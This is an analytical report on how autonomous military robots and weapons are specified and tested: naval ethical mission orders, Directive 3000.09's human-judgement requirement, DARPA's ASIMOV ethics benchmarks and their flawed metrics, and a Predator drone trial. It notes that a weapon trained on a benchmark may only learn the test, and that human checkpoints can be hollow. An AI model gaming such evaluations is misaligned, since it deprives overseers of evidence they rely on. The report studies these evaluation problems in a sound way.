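- **Semantic correctness.** The commander fully understands the mission and can confirm that it will move from task to task as intended in all foreseeable circumstances.
- **Consistent clarity.** The robot executes the same orders that the commander approved, and no later translation can change their meaning.
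- **Executable composition.** The orders consist entirely of tasks that people already trust this robot to perform, and the robot can recognise when a task has failed or a constraint is about to be broken.

Brutzman and colleagues propose a practical test of the first, which is that the officer reviewing the orders should be able to say that the ship's own crew could carry them out. The second can also be tested, because the project converts its missions into several programming languages, and engineers can run the same outcomes through each version and compare the results. The third needs evidence about a real machine in the places where it will work, which checking the orders cannot supply.

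### Sailor overboard

The simplest mission sends a robot to help find a sailor who has fallen from a ship. It has four phases: launch, rendezvous with the sailor, track the sailor until they are safe, and return. The project defines the outcomes in words, and the table adds a suggested observable test for each one, using a small robot boat and invented figures. The tasks after the arrows come from the published mission.

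| Phase | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Afloat, clear of the ship and answering commands within 60 seconds → rendezvous | Not afloat after 60 seconds → halt, switch on beacon | Ship orders a stop → halt, await orders |
| Rendezvous | Person in the water within 50 metres, confirmed by an operator on the ship → track | Nobody found within two minutes of arriving → search | About to enter an area reserved for a rescue helicopter → return |
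| Track sailor until safe | Rescue crew report the sailor aboard → return | No confirmed sighting for 30 seconds → return | About to come within 30 metres of the rescue boat → return |
| Return | Stopped inside the recovery area → prepare for pickup | Battery too low to arrive → halt, switch on beacon | Recovery area blocked → halt, await orders |

"Sailor safe" is the most important outcome, but it is hard for the robot to judge. If the sailor's head disappears from the camera's view, the crew may have pulled the sailor out, or the sailor may have gone under. The test in the table therefore relies on the people who have the sailor in their boat.

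Four phases with three outcomes each give at most 81 (3⁴) sequences, few enough for a person to check them all. The published mission, in code based on a design by McGhee, has eight tasks because it includes a separate search and three ways of closing the mission. Some outcomes end it early, so there are only 29 sequences from launch to a closing task. Ten phases in a row could produce 59,049 sequences, which is a good reason to keep the top level of a mission short and put the detail inside the tasks.

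The 29 sequences also show a problem with the definition of success. Nine end in the task marked "Operations complete, final success state", but the robot tracked the sailor until the sailor was safe in only two of those nine. In four it reached the tracking task but did not succeed at it, and in the other three it never reached that task. This happens because all three outcomes of tracking lead to the same next task, the return to the ship. Even a robot that fails to launch ends with the status "mission complete" if it then halts and switches on its beacon.

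These orders may be sensible, because the ship is conducting its own rescue and a robot that has lost the sailor could get in the way. But the final status shows only whether the robot closed down in an orderly way, which is a matter of performance, and not whether it helped the sailor. Counting completed missions would therefore be a badly misleading way to compare robots. The outcome of the tracking task is a better measure, and the ship's record of whether the crew recovered the sailor is better still. To the method's credit, this fault in the final status is easy to find once every sequence is on one page.

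A designer might want the robot to search again if it loses the sailor. That would create a loop between tracking and searching, so there would be no limit on the number of possible task sequences. The designer could instead add a second search task that can run only once, or put the repeated searching inside the tracking task with a time limit. Either option keeps the mission checkable, but the need to check it then affects what the robot does.

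### The lifeboat and the pirates

In the second mission, the rescue takes place over the horizon. A robot has to find a drifting lifeboat, report its position, mark it with a beacon and stay with it until another vessel or aircraft takes over. Contact with the ship may be intermittent, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the robot should do when it gets no reply. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes preset time limits and a plan for low fuel. A robot running out of fuel may land on the lifeboat, attach itself to it or drift nearby, and keep a beacon going while it has power. The planners accept the possible loss of the robot in order to keep track of the people in the lifeboat.

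In the third mission, pirates in small boats are trying to seize a merchant ship, and the robot carries weapons. It has to overtake them and then go through a series of steps before it may attack:

1. Confirm with the ship that the mission is authorised.
2. Photograph all nearby vessels and classify each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown.
3. Get a person to confirm the classifications.
4. Warn the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio.
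5. Watch how they respond, and ask whether to escalate. Warning shots are available to the human commander.
6. Attack the pirate boats in order of priority, for as long as authority to use lethal force remains in effect.

If ammunition runs low, the robot can hold some in reserve or fight to the finish. The report presents this choice as an ethical problem for the humans and the machine together, and does not resolve it.

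Much of the mission depends on two questions in the diagrams, whether the pirates are retreating and whether they are attacking, but neither has a threshold. A boat that turns away may be leaving or circling round for another approach, and a tester would need a distance, a speed or a period of time to tell the two apart. The diagrams mark both questions as transmissions, so presumably they are answered by a person, who is better able to judge. Even so, two officers could score the same manoeuvre differently.

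Both missions also contain loops, such as "repeat until conditions change". Brutzman and McGhee explain that people keep these from running without limit through new orders or presets. Even so, the simple count of sequences no longer applies. A tester has to set a maximum number of repeats, or check one pass through the loop and show separately that it always ends.

### Why the hospital ship is hardest

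In the fourth mission, a swarm of robots defends a group of ships in harbour. An enemy team secretly boards a hospital ship and attaches devices that imitate a warship's electronic signals. When the enemy switches them on, the swarm detects a threat.

The project wrote two versions of the defence. In the first, the robots sense, decide and act in a short cycle. The signal is stronger than the preset threshold, so they move in and attack, and the hospital ship is damaged or sunk. This would be a war crime. In the second, the robots also try to identify the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, using other information as well as the signal, and then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, the robots raise the alarm and the search for the intruders begins.

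This mission is difficult because the enemy has studied the measure that triggers an attack and arranged for a protected ship to exceed it, whereas the other missions are difficult because of distance, lost communications or the use of weapons. The measure is signal strength, which is only a proxy for hostility, though it may have worked well in every earlier exercise. The swarm meets its own criterion and still produces the worst possible outcome, an attack on the protected ship.

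The comparison shows that the simple design is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for the alternative. The second version differs in two ways, the identification step and the human check, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Both also work perfectly in the story, but a cleverer enemy might fool the identification step too, and the person at the diagram's "rapid-response human checkpoint" may have only seconds to decide and only the robots' own data to rely on.

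The test also counts only one kind of error, so a swarm that never attacks anything would pass it. Brutzman and colleagues recall the bombing of the USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, when attackers approached in a small boat that looked harmless and the crew's rules of engagement hindered their response. A fair trial would mix decoys with real attackers and report both how often the robots attack a protected ship and how often they let a real attacker through.

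### Four levels of qualification

Navies qualify people for a job before trusting them with it. Brutzman and colleagues propose doing the same for robots, with the four missions as the levels of qualification.

| Level | What the robot may do | Example mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Help save lives, close to the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Help save lives at long distance | Search and rescue |
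| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Use lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy is deceiving it, with human confirmation of identity and authority to fire | Defending other ships |

To qualify, a robot would go through scenarios in a virtual environment, with its real hardware and software connected. In some of them, testers would try to provoke it into breaking a constraint. They would keep the record of every decision as a certificate for that version of the machine, so a software update would presumably mean testing again.

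The levels describe operating conditions but not success criteria. They do not specify how many attempts a robot gets, how many errors are acceptable or how realistic the deception has to be. One robot might resist a crude decoy 20 times and another might resist a sophisticated one 2,000 times, and both could qualify as Level 4.

CNA (2021), a US research organisation, compiled a longer list of things to test, drawing 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Each is a question that buyers can turn into a requirement. One example, from a CNA news release (2022), is whether a system can recognise a symbol such as the Red Cross, which applies directly to the hospital ship. This is only an objective until someone specifies the distance, viewing angle, weather and pass mark. Other questions concern people, such as whether commanders and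 engineers have been trained in the law of armed conflict.

The Naval Postgraduate School has drafted a version of its ontology that includes questions such as whether everyone involved has identified the important terms that need defining. Including a question in the ontology gives it a fixed place in the mission's records, but a person still has to find the answer.

### What the checks leave untested

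The formal checks can show that orders are complete and consistent, but they assume that the robot's reports are correct. In a rehearsal, the tester types "succeed" and the mission continues, even if the robot would have had no way to determine that the sailor was safe.

The researchers accept that they cannot exhaustively test everything that happens inside a task. They instead treat a fault there as a task failure, and the orders already specify what happens after failure. A time limit covers any task that never finishes. This approach works only for faults that the robot detects. If its camera misidentifies a floating jacket as a sailor, the robot reports success and follows the orders for success, even though the task has failed.

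If each of the four reports in the sailor mission were correct 98% of the time and the errors were independent, about one mission in thirteen would contain at least one false report, even though all 29 sequences had passed inspection. Testers could measure the real rate by floating a dummy in the water and comparing each report with what actually happened. Middleton proposed the same comparison of perceived and actual position for the ground vehicle. The comparison would also have to cover exceptions, because a constraint works only if the robot detects that it is about to break it.

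This matters most in identification. Brutzman and colleagues reject AI for directing a mission because they consider statistical pattern recognition easily confused and inherently unpredictable. They accept that machine learning, carefully applied, can help classify ships from noisy sensor data. This moves the unpredictable component to a lower level, where it can do less damage, but the decision to attack still depends on its output. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School list among the method's current limitations that it supports maritime operations in which identification is "tractable", whereas in the hospital ship case an enemy has tried to make it difficult.

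Phoenix and Aries both completed missions in the ocean, but those missions predated the exception outcome, and neither vehicle carried ethical constraints. By 2020 people had run the eight-task sailor mission interactively, typing in the outcomes, and the researchers had laid out all four missions in AUV Workbench. They had not yet upgraded the simulator to support the current version of the command language. Their report recommends field experiments as a next step.

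In December 2020 a programmer, Jon Cefalu, demonstrated a tool that tests every variation of a mission and detects loops. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3, to supply an unscripted opponent, which a fixed set of scenarios lacks. Some of its replies were outlandish. A project in 2021 worked on recording data from field trials and simulations in common formats so that testers could replay them. The latest dated event on the website is a symposium in March 2022, and the site still describes certification through field experiments as future work.

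### Who is responsible

The project rests on the view that moral responsibility stays with people, because a robot is an object and cannot bear blame. Naval commanders already answer for distant crews and automated weapons that they do not control from moment to moment. It is fair to hold them responsible for a result only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. The researchers argue that checked orders made up of trusted tasks allow commanders to foresee results in this way.

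Lucas (2013), a philosopher who worked with the group, reaches a similar position by asking what people need from these machines. He sees no need for them to reason about morality. They should work reliably, safely and within international law, and if this is not yet achievable, engineers should stop until it is. This makes the problem much more manageable, since engineers know how to test reliability. But complying with the law can itself require moral judgement, and the law is not a list of conditions that a sensor can check.

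The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that using lethal robots is inherently unethical because nobody can hold a robot accountable. The group replies that accountability never passes to the robot. This reply is convincing for the sailor mission, where an officer has seen all 29 sequences and can take over at any moment. It is less convincing when a false identification far away causes the harm. The officer could foresee that the robot would attack whatever it classified as a pirate, but not that it would misclassify a particular fishing boat.

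The researchers would assign some of that blame to the manufacturer or programmer if trust in the product was misplaced. They also hold that whoever deploys a lethal robot is liable for what it does, even if nobody foresaw it. These two claims are consistent with their test of foreseeability only if "unforeseen" means something the commander should have anticipated. To decide after an accident whether the commander should have anticipated it, an investigator would need to know the error rates the commander had seen before launch, which the formal checks do not produce.

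Better records would help with part of this. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures to show who issued each order, and a shared ledger that would reveal any missing message. If an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship, the navy could use these records to show that no commander had ordered the attack. They could also prove that a commander approved an order, but not that approving it was reasonable.

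Opponents of autonomous weapons, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, object that machines lack the human judgement needed for proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The project's method partly supports this objection. Because its constraints must be either true or false and proportionality can't be expressed that way, a person has to make the judgement.

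How much human authorisation protects anyone depends on when it is given. The report allows a person to authorise force either in real time or in advance, with the authorisation stored in the robot's memory, because missions have to continue when communications fail. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who looks at a photograph of a boat and approves an attack is clearly exercising some judgment, but one who gave permission three days earlier, before the boat was there, has judged only the kind of situation the robot might meet. Both approvals would satisfy the constraint "lethal force authorised".

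## Scoring the ethical performance of autonomous weapons

The naval researchers left it to people and the law to decide whether an order was ethical. The US Department of Defense has ethical principles of its own for AI, which it adopted in February 2020. It applies them to weapons through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). There are five:

- **Responsible.** Staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
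- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- **Reliable.** Each system has well-defined uses, and people test its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable.** The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

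None of these goals has a threshold. The directive assigned two senior officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them. More than two and a half years later, the Department of Defense guidebook for testers said the principles still had "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation" in autonomous systems.

To illustrate the difficulty, the guidebook describes a system that commanders want for an upcoming operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the conditions it will face, and it has already misbehaved several times, but deploying it immediately might save lives. The guidebook does not say whether commanders can ethically use it. To test whether a system is "reliable", someone would have to decide how many unexplained actions are acceptable in a given number of hours, and whether the lives at stake change that limit.

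### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The boundary is disputed, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions.

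Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The exceptions are semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as those that shoot down missiles in a sudden attack on a base or ship.

Some of the directive's requirements are nearly testable. For example, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. A tester can mark a boundary on a range, set a time limit and count how often the weapon exceeds either.

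The best-known requirement is much harder to test. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level depends on the situation. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. People can also exercise judgment at several points, from choosing the weapon to confirming its target.

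Testers can't observe an operator's judgement directly, so they have to use a proxy, such as how often operators reject a system's recommendations. Suppose operators reject 2 of every 100 targets that a system recommends. The system may be right 98% of the time, or the operators may be approving nearly everything without checking. Testers could distinguish these cases by planting ten false targets among ninety real ones and recording how many of each the operators reject. That would measure how well operators catch errors, but someone would still have to choose the pass mark.

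This test doesn't work for a weapon that selects its own targets, because no operator reviews them. Evaluators could instead ask the commander to predict what the weapon will attack in fifty simulated missions, then compare the predictions with the results. A commander whose predictions are often wrong can hardly be exercising much judgement when launching the weapon.

Allied forces also do not share a single requirement on human judgement. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, reports three official wordings among Australia's coalition partners, so a weapon could meet one ally's requirement but not another's.

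### From a principle to something a tester can observe

In January 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited bids to build the missing tests. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out two 12-month phases of work. The program will produce a benchmark, a standard set of tests with a scoring method, and will not build weapons or the software that controls them. The benchmark should score how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a weapon is to perform in it.

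Scoring a weapon's ethical performance requires measuring both its mistakes and the difficulty of its trials, because a weapon that never makes a mistake against isolated tanks in a desert may still be unfit to attack a tank parked beside a clinic. The four naval qualification levels had no way to record how hard each trial was, and a difficulty score would fill that gap.

Contractors have to break each principle into attributes, then into values and behaviours, and finally into observables, pieces of information a tester can extract and count. The first three columns of the table follow DARPA's examples. The last column lists what a tester might look at.

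| Principle | Attribute | Value or behaviour | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercise care | Operators and the system take due care for the situation | Whether the system looked for people within the blast radius |
| Equitable | Minimise bias | Developers took deliberate steps to minimise bias | Records of how developers chose and checked the training data |
| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers used auditable methods, data and documentation | Whether an auditor can trace a decision to its inputs |
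| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | People can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Time between a stop command and the system stopping |
| Governable | Fulfil intended function | The system detects and avoids unintended consequences | Predicted damage compared with actual damage |

Two of the five rows describe what developers did. A simulated battle cannot show whether they took care to avoid bias, so part of the score has to come from inspecting paperwork. A weapon could therefore score well on "equitable" because its developers documented their efforts well, even if those efforts failed.

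The principles also overlap. The directive puts the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under "governable", but DARPA's example puts it under "reliable". If the benchmark reports a separate level for each principle, a faulty off switch would lower either the "governable" or the "reliable" score, depending on who decomposed the principles.

DARPA suggests three kinds of observables. Some concern how the weapon senses its target, such as detection and identification. Others describe the scene, including weather, nearby people and property, and zones the weapon must keep out of. The rest concern the decision to attack: the commander's intent, the rules of engagement, the expected collateral damage, the force used and whether an alternative was available.

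Several of these are easy to record, but "proportional force" is not. A collateral damage estimate covers the expected harm to civilians, but proportionality also depends on the military advantage. To score it, someone has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because sensors can't measure that.

### Readiness levels and ethical difficulty

Engineers have used technology readiness levels since the 1970s to describe how far an invention has progressed from idea to proven equipment. DARPA wants a similar scale for ethics, called autonomy readiness levels. A weapon's full score would list one level for each ethical principle, such as 5 for "responsible" and 8 for "equitable". Each contractor decides how many levels there are, what they mean and what evidence each one needs.

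Combining the levels into one number can hide a low score on one principle. In a hypothetical case, one weapon scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and another scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Both average 6.8, but if the 2 is for "governable", nobody may be able to reliably switch off the first weapon. A minimum level for every principle would catch this. DARPA asks bidders to explain any weighting they use.

The comparison with technology readiness is also limited because a weapon's ethical readiness can fall overnight if the rules of engagement change, even if the machine stays the same, whereas new orders do not lower the technology readiness of an engine. An ethical readiness level therefore means little without the scenarios and rules used to assess it.

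Contractors make the scenarios harder by adding more forces, cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement, bringing civilians closer or having the enemy practise deception. The added difficulty can be technical or ethical. Poor communications may make a task technically harder while the right decision stays obvious, and a scenario with perfect information can still be ethically hard, for instance when a lawful attack would kill several civilians. Exam boards often estimate a question's difficulty from the share of candidates who get it wrong, but using this method with weapon software would not separate the two kinds of difficulty.

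### Test ports

Often a weapon's only output is whether it attacks, which shows little about the reasoning behind the decision. DARPA therefore wants "test ports", where testers can read the information the software used to reach its decision.

Suppose a weapon holds fire in 95 of 100 simulated scenes in which an attack would be wrong, but the test ports show that it recognised the protected person or building in only 60 of them. In the other 35 scenes where it held fire, it had lost track of the target. A better camera might then make the weapon more dangerous, because it could keep track of the target and fire.

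DARPA compares scoring ethical performance to a confusion matrix, the table engineers use to count each kind of correct and incorrect answer a classifier gives. An ethical version would count justified attacks, unjustified attacks, justified restraint and unjustified restraint. Counting unjustified restraint would help identify a weapon that avoids unjustified attacks only by never firing. DARPA says such a matrix may be possible one day. Someone would first have to label each scene with the right answer.

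Test ports also require access to the software. The program's trials use open-source algorithms or others whose workings are visible, and DARPA acknowledges that future weapons may have to expose at least part of their reasoning. The Department of Defense guidebook warns testers to expect vendors to withhold key data as proprietary. Even with full access, a neural network may have no internal step that corresponds to "noticed the ambulance", and the software's explanation of a choice may not describe what actually determined it.

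The aim is to assess ethical reasoning separately from technical skill. Contractors use synthetic camera, infrared, laser and radar scenes, which the government may check against real sensor data in the second phase. Separating the two helps developers find out what went wrong, but it cannot replace a test of the whole weapon, because software that reasons correctly can still kill a farmer if the weapon misidentifies him as a combatant.

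### Three measures of a good benchmark

The benchmark needs an evaluation of its own, and DARPA set three measures for it. The worked examples are from the solicitation.

| Measure | What it records | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score | 800 of 1,000 scenarios = 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How often the score holds when a scenario varies slightly | 30 of 50 similar scenarios = 60% | 68% | 95% |
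| Compactness | Number of inputs in the full version divided by the number in a reduced one | 100 inputs cut to 40 = 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

A contractor would need 34 matching scores out of 50 in the first phase and 48 in the second. The repeatability example would miss even the first target. The slight variations include showing the same scene by radar instead of infrared and removing the information from one test port.

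Coverage and repeatability each have two possible meanings. DARPA's formula for repeatability counts how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level, but its worked example counts how often the benchmark returns the *same* score. If a weapon that ignores ambulances deserves level 3 for "responsible" but the benchmark gives it level 8 in 48 of 50 variations, repeatability is 96% by the worked example, which meets the stricter target. By the formula, it is at most 4%, because only the other two scores could be correct.

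The formula is the better measure, but it can be used only if someone knows the correct level, which is what the program exists to establish. Coverage has the same weakness because DARPA explains "accurately measure" as scoring a scenario "correctly, or without outputting an error", and software can easily run without an error and still produce a wrong answer.

On the looser readings of coverage and repeatability, a benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 on every principle in every scenario would score 100% on both. It would also be very compact, because it would need almost no inputs. The government team that judges whether the coverage is adequate and the outside advisers who review the results would reject it, even though all three numbers would be excellent. Those numbers don't provide evidence of construct validity, which here means that a score for "responsible" reflects responsible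 conduct.

A useful fourth measure would be how often a benchmark's score changes in the right direction when a single morally important detail changes. Testers could write pairs of scenarios that differ only in that detail, such as a child walking into view. This would penalise a benchmark for missing important changes, whereas repeatability only rewards it for giving the same score when nothing important has changed. People would still have to agree on which details matter, though that is easier than agreeing on a level from scratch.

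Benchmarks need to be compact because military testers can't collect a hundred inputs for every trial. The definition allows a reduced benchmark to keep only 90% of the coverage achieved in the first phase. If first-phase coverage was 80%, the reduced version could cover as little as 72% of scenarios, well below the 95% that DARPA wants in the second phase. The lost scenarios might also be the ones that matter most. For example, an input that detects a white flag would be an obvious candidate for removal because it would be irrelevant to nearly every scene.

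### How the contractors approached it

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, which went to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024).

CoVar set out to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of things and their relationships that both people and software can read. One link might record that a tank is beside a clinic, and another that the commander wants the road kept open. CoVar plans to calculate an "ethical challenge rating" from the graph and describes the project as defining "a new mathematics of ethics".

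A graph lets a reviewer see which facts went into a rating and spot omissions, such as a missing link between the tank and the clinic. The rating still depends on how much each link counts, and two teams could draw identical graphs but weight the links differently. People have to choose those weights, although the mathematics would make them explicit.

Saab uses an approach it calls incremental stressing, which it compares to adaptive testing, where an exam becomes harder or easier depending on the candidate's answers. This is an efficient way to find the point where a weapon starts to fail. Saab also expects it to help autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions. But once developers train a weapon on the benchmark, a high score may show only that the weapon has learned the test, so evaluators would need to withhold some scenarios from training.

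Arizona State University and UNSW, in Australia, share the DARPA contract. Both universities are bringing research in military ethics to the project, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The framework would assess ethical readiness as well as technical ability (UNSW, 2025).

### Measuring agreement with trusted people

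Another DARPA program, In the Moment, began in 2022 with the different assumption that capable people disagree about some hard decisions and there is no right answer to score against. Its main subject is battlefield triage, in which a medic must choose whom to treat first.

Researchers identify attributes that shape trusted medics' decisions, then calculate how closely an algorithm's choices align with those of a particular person. For the evaluation, DARPA planned to show triage professionals a set of decisions without revealing whether a human or an algorithm made each one. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

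Comparing an algorithm's choices with a human's avoids the need for a "correct level", but the result depends on which human is chosen. If two respected medics each make 100 choices between two patients and agree on 70, an algorithm that matches the first medic in 90 cases can match the second in at most 80. Neither figure shows which medic is right, and if both share a bias, an algorithm can copy it and score well.

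Triage is also a favourable case for the method, because the medics whose trust it measures are at least trying to help the patients. With weapons, it would measure the trust of officers, not of the people living near the target. Spiekermann and Winkler's fashion shop showed how much an objective can depend on who is consulted, and the stakes there were much lower.

The two methods could be used for different scenarios. Where the law is clear, as with an attack on a clearly marked hospital that nobody is using for military purposes, a benchmark can mark a decision right or wrong. It can't do so for an attack that the law permits but that a good officer might still refuse to make. DARPA's plan for the second phase of ASIMOV includes dilemmas of this kind. For these, the spread of answers from experienced people may be more informative than a single score. If officers split evenly, the best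 response for a weapon may be to stop and ask a human.

### Whether ethics can be scored

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that it makes sense to score a weapon's ethics. Ethics "isn't quantitative", he told The New Republic. An AI can practise chess billions of times, whereas a person develops moral character over a lifetime by learning from poor decisions. The magazine adds that a machine has nothing to lose and feels no guilt.

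One reply is that a weapon does not need a character. Examiners judge learner drivers by how they drive, and Lucas, the philosopher who worked with the naval group, likewise asked only that robots operate reliably, safely and within the law. One applicant to the program told The New Republic that engineers could, in theory, program an AI to follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. This is a serious point because soldiers do commit atrocities out of fear or revenge.

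A benchmark answers Asaro's objection best where the rules are clear. The objection is stronger when a situation arises that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, and someone has to notice that following them would be wrong. DARPA does want to know how a system performs when its initial assumptions turn out to be false. But people devise a benchmark's scenarios in advance, or design the software that generates them, so a high score is weakest as evidence about the unforeseen situations that worry Asaro most.

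Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told the magazine that for a machine doubt is more like probability, and that considering every alternative action quickly requires too much computation. A probability can express uncertainty about facts, such as a 60% chance that a figure is carrying a rifle, but an officer who knows all the facts may still doubt whether to fire. A benchmark could usefully record whether the weapon considered an alternative, but it would measure only doubt about the facts.

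A score might also weaken the human judgement that the directive is supposed to protect. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for a contract, fears that soldiers will say they killed someone because the computer told them to. An official certificate of ethical readiness would make that excuse more tempting. The planted-target test could show whether a score weakens operators' judgement. Testers would give two groups of operators the same system, tell only one group that it has a high ethical score, and compare how many false targets each group approves.

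In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that responsibility in war remains with humans, and that people should ask whether their present course leads to a more violent future instead of what would make a weapon legally compliant. No readiness level could settle her question, because having such weapons might make governments more willing to go to war even if each one performed impeccably in its tests.

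DARPA makes a modest claim in response. T. J. Klausutis, who manages ASIMOV, said in the DARPA announcement that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. On this view, a failure would also be useful. One former DARPA director estimated that 85 to 90% of the agency's projects fail.

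That is a good defence of the research, provided the program can produce a negative result. Under the looser readings of coverage and repeatability, a meaningless benchmark could hit its targets and look like a success. Contractors would have to show that their scores are correct under the stricter readings, and if they could not, that would be real evidence for Asaro's side.

Some critics object that RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Lockheed Martin, which make weapons, are doing the work. One rejected applicant compared the award to a headline in a satirical newspaper. Asaro was less troubled, because he thinks arms companies already set the ethical terms for their own products. As checks on the work, a government team evaluates the benchmarks independently, DARPA has promised to make the work public, and a separate group advises on ethical, legal and social implications. That group can comment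 on the scenarios and scores, but the solicitation gives it no veto.

### The program and the directive in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025, according to The New Republic. In May 2025 Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, announced that it was working with the CoVar and Kitware teams. If the contracts kept to the original timetable, the first phase ended around the end of 2025. The program's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, describes only the program's aims, without coverage or repeatability figures.

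Meanwhile, the policy that the benchmark would support came under pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute was about what one company would allow, so it is indirect evidence of how the Pentagon will test its weapons.

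On 5 June President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives as early September. The order is partly intended to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how a revised directive would prevent attacks on friendly forces and protect civilians. Gallego (2026) was particularly concerned about changes that would compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

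Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for changing policy. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying that different uses of autonomy carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them. His examples include machines that hunt for mines and space interceptors that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile. Evaluators could reasonably ask for different evidence about a mine-hunter than about a weapon that attacks people. But Michael also expects policy to change more often than it has before, and each change could make earlier readiness scores out of date.

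Congress may put the directive's central phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase sets a threshold, so the department's testers would still have to decide what to measure and how much is enough.

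## Testing the Predator drone against its specification and its mission

A requirements document for an earlier military drone, the RQ-1 Predator, did specify what to measure and what level of performance was enough. Two official test organisations still drew opposite conclusions from the same trial in October 2000.

General Atomics of San Diego built the Predator to circle over an area for up to a day and send back live video. A pilot on the ground flies it with a stick through a radio or satellite link. It is slow and light, with a wingspan of nearly 49 ft (15 metres). The US Air Force bought it in systems of four aircraft and a ground control station.

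### Requirements written after the aircraft

Military users normally write down what they need before anyone builds it. The Predator instead began in 1994 as a technology demonstration, and the command that represented its users decided it had enough "military utility" to justify buying more. The Air Force approved a requirements document only in July 1997, after Predators had flown over Bosnia.

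The document required more than the demonstration aircraft could do, according to the *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees weapons testing for the Pentagon. The Air Force now wanted a de-icing system, better radios and continuous coverage of a battlefield up to 400 nautical miles (740 km) from base. The threshold for coverage was 75% "effective time on station", not counting time lost to weather.

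A unit could not reach the 75% figure by flying one Predator at a time. In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2001), an Air Force official described a typical long flight as 400 nautical miles out, about 14 hours over the area and 400 nautical miles back, which takes about 24 hours in total. Even with no breakdowns and no time on the ground between flights, one aircraft at a time could watch the area for only about 58% of the day. To reach 75%, a second Predator had to set out before the first came home, with one ground station controlling both. The Air Force had to develop a procedure for this, called relief on station.

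### The October 2000 test

The Air Force's test centre ran the trial in Nevada, with one system of four aircraft and 58 people. Testers first collected reliability data from several months of training flights. They then flew two sorties to examine particular jobs, including support for air strikes, search and rescue, and correcting mortar fire. Finally, the unit simulated a deployment and tried to keep continuous watch for seven days while analysts assessed the images.

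The unit flew little more than half the planned hours during the seven days. The commander barred flights with the wings that release de-icing glycol because the program office had discovered an unsafe flight profile. Without those wings, the aircraft could not fly through cloud. Bad weather grounded it three times, and the test range was unavailable for another 24 hours. The crews also trained regularly over the same ranges, so little surprised them. DOT&E listed these limitations but judged the test adequate for its conclusions.

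| What the Air Force needed | What the test found |
|---|---|
| On station 75% of the time at 400 nautical miles | About 60%, by extrapolation, if crews used relief on station |
| Target coordinates within a set error | About twice the permitted error when more than 10,000 ft from the target |
| Good images from 30,000 ft away | Only in daylight or from closer |
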